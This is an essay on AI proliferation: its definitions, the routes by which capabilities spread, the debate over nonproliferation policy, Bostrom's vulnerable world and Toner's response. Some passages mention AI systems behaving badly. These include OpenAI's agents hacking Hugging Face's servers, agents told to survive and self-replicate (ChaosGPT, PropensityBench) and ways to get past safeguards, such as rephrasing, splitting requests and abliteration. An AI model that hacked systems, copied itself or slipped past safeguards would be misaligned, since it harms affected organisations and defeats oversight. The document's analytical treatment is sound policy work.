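# AI proliferation: what it means for a general-purpose technology, and how its risk can be evaluated

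## What proliferation means, and what can spread when AI spreads

AI proliferation is the spread of dangerous AI capabilities, or of the means to obtain them, to people, groups and states that did not have them before. The word comes from weapons policy, where it has two senses. Horizontal proliferation occurs when a country without nuclear weapons acquires them, and vertical proliferation occurs when a country that already has them improves its stockpile. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, an introduction from the Federation of American Scientists, uses these definitions. In Project Syndicate's *The Other Proliferation*, the former American diplomat Richard Haass also counts enlarging an arsenal as vertical proliferation, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Nuclear Proliferation?* covers both senses with the phrase "spread or increase". One kind can lead to the other. Haass gives the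 example of North Korea, whose growing arsenal has added to public pressure in South Korea for the country to have its own bomb.

In AI, vertical proliferation would mean that a company with a powerful model trains a more powerful one. This happens every few months, and hardly anyone calls it proliferation. The disputes are about horizontal proliferation, in which others gain the capabilities that the leading developers have. These disputes are harder to state than the nuclear ones because a bomb is an object, while an AI capability can reach a new party as a file, as the knowledge needed to build a model, or just as permission to use one.

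### How a model is made and how it reaches its users

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, a computer feeds the network examples (such as a passage of text with the continuation hidden), checks its answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The main stage of training uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. This computing power is known as compute. In a later stage, developers train the model further on chosen material and reward it for good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. Building a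 leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The expensive process of training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and alter the model without repeating that work. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once their weights are out, with nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex infrastructure. The largest models still need specialised chips to run as well as to train, so the file is of little use to someone who can neither buy nor rent them. But a group that could never afford to train such a model may well be able to afford to run it.

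People usually use AI through a system built around a model. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that OpenAI built from several models, a chat window, web access and content filters. The developers of most frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) keep the weights private and run the models as online services. A model that outsiders can use only through such a service is closed-weight. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights for anyone to download. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared a model to a helper. Some companies control your dealings with the helper, he said, while others let you take it home.

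*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a spectrum of access, from models that a company uses only internally, through several kinds of hosted service, to the unconditional release of weights, data and code. Zhang puts the critical boundary at the point where the public can download the weights, because the developer can then no longer update its filters, monitor how customers use the model, revoke their access or shut the system down. Refusal training, filters, monitoring and checks on users are commonly called safeguards, and most of them last only while the model runs on a server whose operator enforces them.

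Economists call a technology such as electricity general-purpose because most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving and it prompts further inventions. "General-purpose AI" has a narrower meaning, a model that can perform many kinds of task, though such models make the comparison with electricity plausible. A model's useful and dangerous abilities come in the same file, so they spread together. A model that writes working software, for example, can also help to write malware. Weapons policy uses the term dual-use for goods with both civilian and military purposes. But *Double-edged tech*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, observes that dual-use controls depend on identifying which uses are risky, and that this is hard for a technology whose full range of abilities even specialists struggle to test.

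Different uses of AI also spread in different ways. *Countering the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2025), which announces a research project at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), criticizes the tendency in policy debate to reduce AI proliferation to armed groups acquiring autonomous weapons. A militia's ability to convert commercial drones depends on hardware, cost and mechanical skill. Making a language model takes data, compute and talent in quite different proportions, but once the model's weights are public, a militia needs little of these to use it.

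### What people mean by AI proliferation

A topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines proliferation as the spread of weapons or technologies, or of things useful in producing them, to actors who did not previously have them. The page notes that people sometimes use "diffusion" instead for AI, and a comment on the page describes drawbacks to both terms. According to the comment, "proliferation" is associated with weapons of mass destruction and could bias discussion against openness from the start. "Diffusion" suggests gradual uptake by a large population, while the concern is about a very small group of users at the cutting edge growing to a moderate size, and what happens if a newcomer behaves badly.

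There is room for both words if they name different things. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through use and adoption, with no implication of danger. Proliferation is the spread of a dangerous capability. A single event can be both: if a hospital and a ransomware gang download the same capable model on the same afternoon, the hospital's download is diffusion and the gang's may be proliferation, and the developer cannot tell them apart. (Usage elsewhere is untidy. Some writers say "diffusion" for growth in the number of actors who can build a model just behind the frontier, which is much closer to proliferation in the sense used here.)

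People who use the term "AI proliferation" define it differently. CFG's *AI governance challenges part 3* defines it as the rapid spread of advanced models with cutting-edge capabilities, through free access, leakage or theft, leading to intentional and unintentional misuse. This definition doesn't cover a company that trains an equivalent model by itself. It also requires misuse, so the spread of a dangerous model that nobody has yet misused would strictly not count, though CFG surely doesn't intend that. One of CFG's own examples also fits the definition badly. In 2023, Stanford researchers built a cheap model called Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model. Alpaca gained some of the OpenAI model's abilities, although nobody had released, leaked or stolen that model.

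Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, a Cambridge dissertation, uses the word for something larger, a whole set of assumptions about where dangerous AI will come from. He starts from the assumptions he thinks current policy makes, which he calls the "Big Compute" paradigm: capable models need enormous computing clusters, few companies can afford those, and governments can therefore find the companies and regulate them. His "Proliferation paradigm" is the situation in which this stops being true. Five developments lead there, and their initials spell SHADOW if one allows both letters of "open-weight":

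- Small models reach dangerous capabilities with so little compute that they fall below the thresholds at which reporting rules apply, and many more people can afford to make them.
- Hidden models escape the notice of regulators, because they fall below a threshold, because their makers fail to report them, or because they sit in another country and users reach them from abroad.
- Augmented models are existing models from which someone has drawn new abilities by better prompting or by fine-tuning, which is a modest amount of further training. Kembery cites an estimate by Davidson and colleagues that such methods can match the gain from 5 to 20 times more training compute at under 1% of the cost.
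- Decentralised processes train or run models on many scattered machines instead of in one large data centre. When Kembery wrote, this was tiny: one network he describes offered 85 high-end chips, while a mid-sized AI company might own 5,400.
- Open-weight models let people skip the training altogether.

This covers much that CFG leaves out. Someone can spread a capability by posting a prompting technique on a forum, without sharing a model. Kembery calls such techniques "capability keys". He also doubts that the frontier is the right place to look. He suggests picturing a high water mark instead, where every older model below the mark still matters because somebody may yet find a way to make it dangerous.

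The drawback is that Kembery's classification is somewhat loose. "Hidden" describes what a regulator knows rather than how AI spreads, and Kembery grants that it is not really a technological pathway. Theft of closed weights, which is central for CFG, has no pathway of its own, though he discusses information security as a remedy. He chose the word "proliferation" to stress the spread of capabilities across actors and models, and says that "sub-frontier", "distributed" or "emerging" would each have captured part of the idea too.

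A third usage stays closest to the arms-control original. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use nonproliferation to mean keeping weaponizable AI out of the hands of rogue actors, specifically terrorist groups and small pariah states. They prefer to compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology because they think the comparison with electricity fails to convey the dangers to national security. They single out rogue actors for the same reason that nuclear policy turned towards terrorists in this century. A superpower has territory and AI projects that a rival can threaten, so deterrence can influence its intentions. Terrorist groups are less predictable, which leaves limiting their capabilities as the remaining option. They propose to do that by tracking AI chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into the AI services that the public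 uses.

So this definition depends on who receives the capability, while CFG's depends on how it reaches them. It covers a terrorist who extracts help from an ordinary hosted chatbot, which CFG's definition does not count as proliferation. It leaves out the spread of the same capability from one great power to another, which falls under deterrence. Even *Superintelligence Strategy* is somewhat loose about this boundary, since its example of chip smuggling is a facility in Singapore diverting chips to China, which is not a small pariah state. UNIDIR refers mainly to malicious non-state actors. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research institute RAND, refers to "untrustworthy actors" and leaves it to whoever runs the controls to decide how much access to tolerate.

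These definitions differ on whether it is proliferation when a company in one country independently trains a model as capable as the best abroad. Under CFG's definition, it is not proliferation until someone publishes or steals the weights. Under Kembery's, it is if the model is small or obscure enough to escape regulators. Under the narrow definition, it depends on the country. Yet in every case a new actor has gained the same capability. There is a good case, then, for defining proliferation without specifying the route or the recipient, as the spread of a dangerous capability, or of the means to it, to actors who did not have it. A definition should not settle in advance whether a particular recipient is likely to do harm or whether anyone could have prevented the spread, because those questions are in dispute.

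*PropensityBench* (2025), a test of whether AI models are inclined to use dangerous capabilities, uses "proliferation" in a different sense. Its "self-proliferation" category covers models that copy themselves or take steps towards doing so, which concerns how a model behaves rather than who obtains it.

### Capability, access and the five routes

A capability is something that a model can do at a stated level. For example, "finds and exploits serious flaws in widely used software with no human help" describes a capability more precisely than "good at hacking," which is too vague. Access is a user's ability to use a system that has that capability. Having access is different from holding the model. Customers of a hosted service can use a model that they do not hold and could not build, but the company can end their access at any time. A spy agency that has stolen a model's weights but has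 no chips to run them on holds the model and cannot yet use it.

Safeguards mostly restrict access to a model's abilities without removing them. A model that refuses to write attack code often still has the ability to write it. Users of a hosted service can sometimes get round a refusal by rephrasing a request or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusal itself. One popular method is "abliteration", which strips a model of its tendency to refuse anything. Peter Garraghan, the founder of the AI security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. So a developer who tests a model in the form customers use learns about hosted use, but rather little about what will happen if the weights get out. For open weights, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore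 calls for worst-case assessment, in which evaluators examine the harm a model could do after malicious fine-tuning.

A dangerous capability can reach someone new by five routes, including distillation and independent development. In distillation, someone trains one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. In independent development, somebody else trains a model with the same capability, using their own data and their own or rented chips.

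| Route | What the new party ends up with | Can the original developer monitor use? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers from the model, subject to the developer's safeguards; no weights | Yes, as far as its logs and user checks reach | Yes, but the user keeps the answers already given |
| Published weights | The complete model, with safeguards that the holder can remove | No | No; websites can delete the file, but copies survive |
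| Stolen or leaked weights | The complete model, perhaps one that the developer never meant to release | No, and it may not know of the loss | No |
| Distillation | A new model with some of the original's abilities | Only while the new party collects outputs from a hosted model | It can refuse further outputs but cannot recall the new model |
| Independent development | A model of the builder's own | No | No; governments can at most restrict inputs such as chips |

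### One capability by each route

Suppose that a developer has trained a model that can read the code of a widely used program, find a flaw that would let an outsider take over a computer, and write an attack that exploits it. This is plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and Zhang notes that in 2026 the American developer Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public release because of cybersecurity concerns. Suppose also that a criminal gang has two competent programmers who want to find flaws of this kind but cannot do so by themselves.

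If the developer sells the model as a hosted service, the gang can open an account. The model will probably refuse a blunt request, so the gang claims to be testing its own product. This claim is hard to disprove, because defenders who want to repair flaws make much the same requests as attackers who want to exploit them. Safeguards can therefore block defenders too. When OpenAI's agents hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, safeguards on advanced closed models blocked Hugging Face's own investigation as a suspected attack, so its staff used open-weight models instead. Still, a hosting company can catch some misuse. Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. If the developer bans the gang's account,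 the gang loses the capability that day, but it can still exploit the flaws it has already found until the makers of the affected programs repair them and their customers install the repairs.

When the weights are published, the developer has no account to close. The gang can download the file, or a copy from which someone else has already removed the refusals, and search as many programs for flaws as it can afford to. Nobody logs the requests. If the developer discovers a year later that the model is better at finding flaws than its tests suggested, it can post a safer version but can't make anyone switch. Hosting sites can take the old file down, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but this won't stop a gang that already has a copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says an open-weight release results in "permanent and widely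 distributed access to advanced capabilities". The companies whose programs are at risk get that access too, and may find the flaws first.

If the developer keeps the model in-house, outsiders can get this particular model only through theft or a leak. Two programmers are unlikely to manage a theft, but research cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights. This is only somewhat reassuring, since a state that had stolen a model would have every reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft. A quiet theft creates one new holder, and our gang gains nothing from it unless the thief, or a careless employee, passes the file on. If the file then appears on the open internet,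 as Meta's LLaMA did in 2023 within a week of its release to approved researchers, anyone can get the weights, just as if the developer had published them, but without the preparation that a responsible developer might have made beforehand.

Distillation needs only the access that a paying customer has. The gang, or more plausibly a company with better engineers, sends many programming questions to the hosted model, the teacher, and trains an open-weight model, the student, on the replies. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. What the student learns depends on what the teacher's replies contain. It may come to write much better code and still miss the serious flaws, and only a test for that ability can show whether it does. Because distillation relies on an existing teacher, it does not by itself advance the frontier, but it can bring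 others closer to the frontier faster than they would have got there alone, even when the teacher's weights are closed. The original developer can watch for suspicious patterns of questions and cut the customer off, but by then the student may already be trained and running on machines the developer does not control.

AI can also spread through independent development. The gang cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training, but a rival company or a government can, and neither needs anything from the first developer except perhaps the knowledge that a capability is possible. Sytsma's analysis starts from the idea that once a frontier developer has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware improves, algorithms grow more efficient and knowledge spreads. Kembery suggests that frontier models may speed this up by helping researchers find more efficient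 methods, creating a "slipstream" in which weaker developers follow stronger ones. As in the North Korean case, vertical proliferation feeds horizontal proliferation, but in AI this can happen without fear or rivalry. Each new developer then decides for itself whether to host its model, publish it or lock it up, so the gang may gain access even if the first developer was restrained.

A single project can also use more than one route. Stanford built Alpaca using weights that Meta had shared with researchers and text generated by a closed model, and Stanford's part of the work cost under $600.

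### Why counting models or users misleads

Figures on the spread of AI are easy to find, but ones like the following do not measure proliferation. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI in their daily lives. Hugging Face hosted more than 350,000 models by mid-2024, and a search there for "abliterated" now returns more than 8,000.

The number of AI users is a poor measure of how far a particular capability, such as finding serious software flaws, has proliferated. Nearly all users reach their models through hosted services with safeguards, and most want help with an essay or a spreadsheet. If another hundred million people start using a translation service that cannot find software flaws, diffusion increases considerably, but the flaw-finding capability does not proliferate. The number of models is no better a measure, since a thousand altered copies of one weak model count as a thousand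 models. Even counts of abliterated models, which have had their refusals removed, need careful interpretation. Removing refusals gives the holder access to whatever the model could already do, so a model that could not find serious flaws before still cannot.

Counting holders can also understate the risk. If a hostile state stole one model, the count would rise by only one, but that theft could matter more than all the year's downloads. Download counts measure transfers, not how many people are able to do harm. Kembery describes GPT4chan, a model trained on racist hate speech, which users downloaded nearly 1,500 times before it was taken offline. That figure doesn't show how many of those users ran the model, or how many passed it on to people who were never counted.

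Measures of speed have a similar weakness. CFG lists a "time to proliferate" for several models and gives it as "days" for StyleGAN, an image generator that the chip company Nvidia released openly in 2019. Pictures made with StyleGAN spread online very quickly, but the misuse that CFG mentions, fake social media accounts with StyleGAN faces, came to light only later that year. The figure describes how fast the pictures became popular, while a government would want to know how long it took anyone to acquire and use a harmful ability.

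To measure the proliferation of a capability, researchers would have to specify the capability and its level, find out which models reach that level once their refusals are removed, and establish who can get those models, by what route, and which of those people could not do the same before. The last step also requires facts about people, and Zhang proposes describing potential attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The same download may be useless to a lone amateur but decisive for a gang with two good programmers and a few free months. Researchers would also have to repeat the count, because a new prompting method or a little further training can raise what an old model can do, and the people who downloaded it still have the file.

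## The case for keeping dangerous AI from rogue actors

Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to deter rival states but not terrorists, so they want to limit what terrorists can do. They describe a stand-off between states, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that resembles nuclear deterrence. A country that tries to build an AI strong enough to dominate everyone else should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, perhaps by corrupting the training run or attacking the data centre's cooling system. The threat is believable because the data centre is huge, costly and visible from space.

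A terrorist group offers no clear target for retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and a similar group could do far more harm if an AI system guided it through designing a pathogen, finding the materials and dispersing it. If the group used AI for a cyberattack instead, investigators might never learn whom to punish.

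Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Some AI models will give the people who use them the means to do harm on a very large scale.
2. Some people would use those means whatever the cost to themselves.
3. In certain domains, defenders cannot keep up with attackers.
4. Governments and companies can keep such models from such people at a tolerable cost, at least for some time.

If all four are true, letting these models spread freely is hard to defend. Hendrycks and colleagues devote most of their nonproliferation chapter to how to keep the models away from rogue actors, and they divide the work into compute security, information security and AI security.

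### Chips, secrets and safeguards

Compute security means controlling AI chips to stop rogue actors from training dangerous models or running them at scale. It is based on how governments track enriched uranium, though the comparison has some obvious weak points. A company selling high-end chips would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned resale. Sales to buyers with a good record might be exempt if those buyers reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres to check the chips against records, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. Worn-out chips would go through supervised disposal to prevent chips reported as broken from being secretly resold.

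Safeguards could also be built into the chips. A chip can estimate its position by timing signals between itself and several known landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could shut down. Chips might also require a new cryptographic permission at regular intervals, or connect only to chips on an approved list, which would make it hard to assemble smuggled chips into a training cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to supplement export controls by reducing the number of working chips that smugglers deliver, but don't claim that any of them is foolproof.

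They start with chips because analysts have found a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that more compute makes a better model. Kembery's worry about small models is that a particular dangerous ability may come to need less compute than it does now, and the correlation is weaker evidence against that.

Information security protects the weights and the research ideas behind them. Hendrycks and colleagues give as much attention to insiders as to hackers. An insider could be an employee who posts the model because he believes everyone should have it, or a researcher visiting a rival country whose officials won't let her leave until she talks. They recommend simple measures, such as screens that lock automatically and closed blinds during internal presentations. A more unusual suggestion is that a company could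 announce, truthfully or not, that it has hidden backdoors in its weights, so that a thief would be afraid to use them. They also want governments to tell companies more about how foreign hackers work, and to let them vet job applicants more thoroughly than the law now allows.

Proponents want security that would hold against a well-funded terrorist organisation or an ideological insider. They consider security against a superpower implausible, and reaching that level could take years of extreme effort. They say that at most American AI companies, a double-digit percentage of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing these people would drive talent abroad, and moving the rest to an isolated site would slow the work and raise the risk that a rival responds with sabotage.

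This concession weakens their case less than it seems to, since Hendrycks and colleagues accept that several responsible states will hold dangerous models, and they rely on deterrence to restrain those states. But it means that whether terrorists get a stolen model depends partly on how well the thief guards it. Hendrycks and colleagues can appeal only to the thief's self-interest, though there is a precedent for such self-interest working. After the Soviet collapse, the United States helped Russia secure its enriched uranium and chemical weapons, because unsecured weapons would have endangered both countries.

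AI security concerns the systems that the public can use. Besides refusals and filters, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend "circuit breakers", mechanisms inside a model that interrupt it when its internal processing turns to weapons. Companies would also verify their customers, so that a virologist with a legitimate project could get access to dangerous biological knowledge but a new anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is classified. Hendrycks and colleagues would presume a developer partly liable if someone used its model to cause great harm. They would not require a licence to operate, because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up.

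They call these safeguards "fairly robust" because some systems resisted tens of thousands of attempts before anyone broke them. The figure is mostly evidence that breaking in takes persistence, which gives the company time to notice the customer and close the account. Identity checks matter because without them the same person can come back under another name.

Hendrycks and colleagues don't think that any single measure needs to be perfect. They compare the measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes but leave few ways through when stacked. The comparison fits a hosted service quite well. If an identity check, a filter and the model's own refusals each stopped nine dangerous requests in ten, and failed independently, only one in a thousand would succeed. The comparison fits the strategy as a whole less well, because its three parts mostly block different routes to misuse.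 A gang with a stolen copy of the model doesn't have to pass the identity check. Only the chip controls could still stop it, and they do little if the model runs on hardware that anyone can rent.

### Which technologies should spread

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defenders, and should not if it favours attackers and the attacks could be catastrophic. This rule would not restrict every technology that a criminal might use. Lock-picking tools, for example, may favour burglars, but burglars can't cause a catastrophe with them. Encryption is a good candidate for wide release because it protects many more secrets than it helps anyone steal.

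Hendrycks and colleagues put biological weapons in the restricted class because an engineered pathogen can keep spreading while people wait for a treatment. Vaccines and drugs take a long time to develop, and many ordinary viruses still have no cure. Attacks on infrastructure are in the same class because infrastructure software is hard to update. A browser such as Chrome updates often, which closes newly discovered security holes fairly quickly. A power station or waterworks may leave a hole open for years because operators can't stop the machinery to install a repair, the company that wrote the software has gone out of business, or other equipment only works with the old version. The defender has to close every hole, since an attacker needs only one. The damage can also take a long time to repair. They describe an attack in which hacked thermostats switch on and off every few minutes until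 the surges burn out transformers, which can take years to replace.

These arguments are based on how the attacks work, and they do not measure whether AI helps attackers more than defenders in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues most want to refute people who favour no restrictions at all, but those people start from the belief that AI favours defence. The argument about patching also applies to only part of "cyber", since Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that frequently updated software can be resilient.

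The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because all its abilities come in the same set of weights. The model may be excellent both at finding browser flaws, which the browser's makers can fix in days, and at designing biological viruses, for which there is no such fix. A hosted service can give different customers access to different abilities, but published weights give everyone all of them, so the decision to publish has to depend on the most dangerous one.

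### The line at expert virology

Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement that nobody should publish the weights of a model above certain capability thresholds, such as the skill of an expert virologist. Companies could still build such a model and offer it to verified researchers.

Those who make this case concede that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, and that most release decisions require weighing costs against benefits. They favor withholding a model with an expert virologist's skills because publication is irreversible. Suppose a developer thinks its model is probably harmless. If it waits a year and the model proves harmless, the world has lost a year's use of it. If it publishes at once and the model proves dangerous, the danger remains for as long as anyone keeps a copy, as with a published recipe for a bioweapon. Even a small chance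 of the second mistake can outweigh a large chance of the first. Tests before release provide only limited reassurance, since anyone with the file can later train the model further, for instance on virology papers.

Some dangers would arise if a rogue actor obtained even one copy of a capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a person telling a capable AI agent without safeguards to survive and spread. An early experiment of this kind, ChaosGPT, achieved nothing, but they expect a stronger agent to be more dangerous.

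The argument from irreversibility also assumes that waiting will bring something useful, such as better knowledge or better defences, and that nobody else will publish an equally capable model in the meantime. One developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor releases an equivalent model soon after, which is the reason for the proposed international agreement.

The proposed threshold is also rather vague. Hendrycks and colleagues report that some leading systems, without their biological safeguards, already beat experts on numerous virology benchmarks in early 2025. If test scores define an expert virologist, models had already reached the threshold when it was proposed. If an expert must also be able to guide somebody through real laboratory work, the parties to the agreement would have to agree on how to test that. The precedent is not encouraging either, because the ban is modeled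 on the Biological Weapons Convention, which the paper's own table comparing degrees of control lists under "low control". The paper recommends "medium control" throughout, which corresponds to the international agencies that inspect nuclear and chemical sites.

They say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution, but that it gives governments time to stockpile protective equipment and strengthen infrastructure. Their nuclear vocabulary suggests a greater distance than there is between their position and that of Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who wants societies to use the delay to adapt.

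### Bostrom's urn

The premise that some people would cause mass destruction at any cost to themselves has an older defence that does not depend on AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People can draw balls but cannot put them back. Bostrom attributes the fact that humanity has drawn no black ball so far to luck.

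Bostrom's main example is a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In the thought experiment, physics is different, and anyone can cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists not to publish, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If the government had banned nuclear physics, physicists would have tried to guess the reason. Eventually any bright student could have worked it out. The police could have confiscated some of the glass and batteries, but not all of them. Even in his optimistic version, Bostrom expects that many cities would have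 been lost.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", people who would commit mass destruction and whom no punishment can deter. In a world of eight billion that is over 8,000 people, and a few hundred successful attacks would be enough to ruin civilisation. A more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still pose as great a danger. Most cities would probably survive if a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, but if the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, one success would be enough. This is a large part of why lists of dangerous AI capabilities usually put biology first.

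Reducing the number of would-be attackers doesn't help much. Bostrom suggests that halving it would lower the risk by only 5% or 10%. Since nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be, the number of attackers needed for disaster might be one, ten, or ten thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents disaster only when the number needed lies between the old figure and half of it. That interval spans 0.3 of an order of magnitude (log₁₀ 2), so if the uncertainty covers four orders, halving helps in 0.3/4, or about 7.5%, of cases.

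Bostrom applies this reasoning to motives, but it also works for access, because the risk depends on how many people are both willing and able to do harm. Halving the number of people who can use a dangerous model achieves little, but restricting access from everyone with a computer to a few thousand vetted customers cuts that number by several orders of magnitude. If Bostrom's assumption about the uncertainty is roughly right, Hendrycks and colleagues are correct to fear publication more than theft by a superpower.

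Bostrom's argument is also awkward for those who want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors. He thinks controls on materials work well when the materials are scarce, but they are useless against something as common as glass, and he regards censorship as a stopgap. His general remedy is surveillance. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, whose recordings an AI system checks for suspicious activity before passing them to human officers. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Because some states might refuse to take part, he adds a global authority strong enough to force them.

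An obvious objection to such a surveillance system is that it would itself be a catastrophe, and Bostrom lists many of the reasons. It could protect a dictatorship from revolt, let an intolerant majority hunt down unusual people, and make everyone else cautious and dull. Even if the state built it and kept it switched off, it would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later government could switch on. Bostrom replies that there is still a reason to build it in advance, since nobody could build it in the days or hours that a sudden discovery might allow. A careful project in calm times might also prevent a worse one in a panic, and the design could require the consent of several independent bodies. He doesn't decide whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. He also doesn't claim that a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, exists, only that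 it would be unreasonable to feel confident that none does.

Hendrycks and colleagues can avoid most of this objection by monitoring chips, employees and customers instead of whole populations, but only while dangerous models need scarce chips or come from a few companies. After that, they would rely on resilience, whereas Bostrom would rely on policing for the worst technologies. For the near term, Bostrom also recommends narrower measures. One is to have a few monitored companies synthesise DNA to order, instead of letting everyone own a synthesis machine, which is very similar to keeping a model's weights closed.

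The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the trend that makes Bostrom's hypothesis seem urgent. Many people in technology say that small groups can do ever more damage with guns, germs or computers, but Hanson has yet to see a data series showing this for any of these harms. He also worries that very unlikely, extreme scenarios are a poor basis for policy, much as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law. These objections don't refute Bostrom, because his claim is conditional, but they mean that anyone who wants burdensome restrictions now has to show that a particular capability is becoming easier to obtain and use.

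### Who holds the view in 2026

Fear of AI-assisted terrorism has spread beyond philosophers and strategists. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers reporting on their own models and risk teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. Comparisons with nuclear technology are also common among industry and government leaders. Dnes.bg's *Късметът може да изчезне* ("Luck may run out"), a Bulgarian summary of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, describes the most powerful models as nuclear material that people could turn into weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, cite the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example for AI.

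Governments have also taken up the restrictions, but with rival states in mind. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a de facto licensing regime in the United States, where officials use export controls to decide which models can be released to the public, which only to approved users, and which not at all. They do this partly because they suspect Chinese entities could use American models to attack American infrastructure. China has a similar fear about the United States, and is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. MacCarthy wants the two countries to resolve this through talks. Hendrycks and colleagues would also restrict chips and dangerous weights, but mainly to keep them from terrorists.

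Policymakers and commentators also disagree about how far to extend the controls. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would apply export controls to cloud AI services as well as chips. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* accepts restrictions where a capability has clear military uses or the customer is an adversary's government, but warns that blocking everyone else would send legitimate customers to competitors. The article mentions a Chinese model, released in June, that may match Anthropic's Mythos on cybersecurity and whose developer reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. If both claims are true, American chip controls did not prevent a rival state from developing that capability, but this is weak evidence about whether they could stop a terrorist group, which has no chip industry.

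Chinese companies have typically published their models' weights, so China's turn towards closed models could have some of the same effect as the proposed virology ban, without a treaty. But a government worried about a rival will mostly guard its newest and best models, and an older model that no longer interests a superpower may still be enough for a group like Aum Shinrikyo.

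## The case for delaying the spread and using the time

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, published *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* in 2025, when she was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. She agrees with most of the argument for keeping dangerous AI from terrorists. She accepts that sufficiently capable models could help an attacker kill thousands or millions, and that some people would try, but she rejects the conclusion that the only remedy is to keep such models from these people permanently. She thinks a serious attempt to do this would fail and would take away a good deal of everyone else's freedom.

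Toner argues mainly against Hendrycks and colleagues, whom she reads as wanting to deny access indefinitely. That reading is somewhat unfair, since they say nonproliferation is not a permanent solution. But treaties and licensing systems tend to last a long time, and her argument is about what happens to such controls over time.

### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

Some AI policies focus on whichever models are most advanced at the time. Toner calls this a frontier target. Other policies focus on every model that can do a particular thing, such as help a novice engineer smallpox in a garage, and she calls this a fixed-capability target.

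Each new best model costs more to train than the last, so few companies can build one, and their data centres are hard to hide. But once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

Suppose a government licenses every cluster of more than 10,000 chips, and this year nobody can train a smallpox-capable model on anything smaller. The licence covers everyone who could build such a model. If training becomes ten times more efficient, 1,000 chips will be enough, and the government must either inspect much smaller clusters, of which there are many more, or let people build the model without a licence. If it only wanted to monitor the most advanced models, it could leave the threshold alone or even raise it, because those models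 would need bigger clusters than before.

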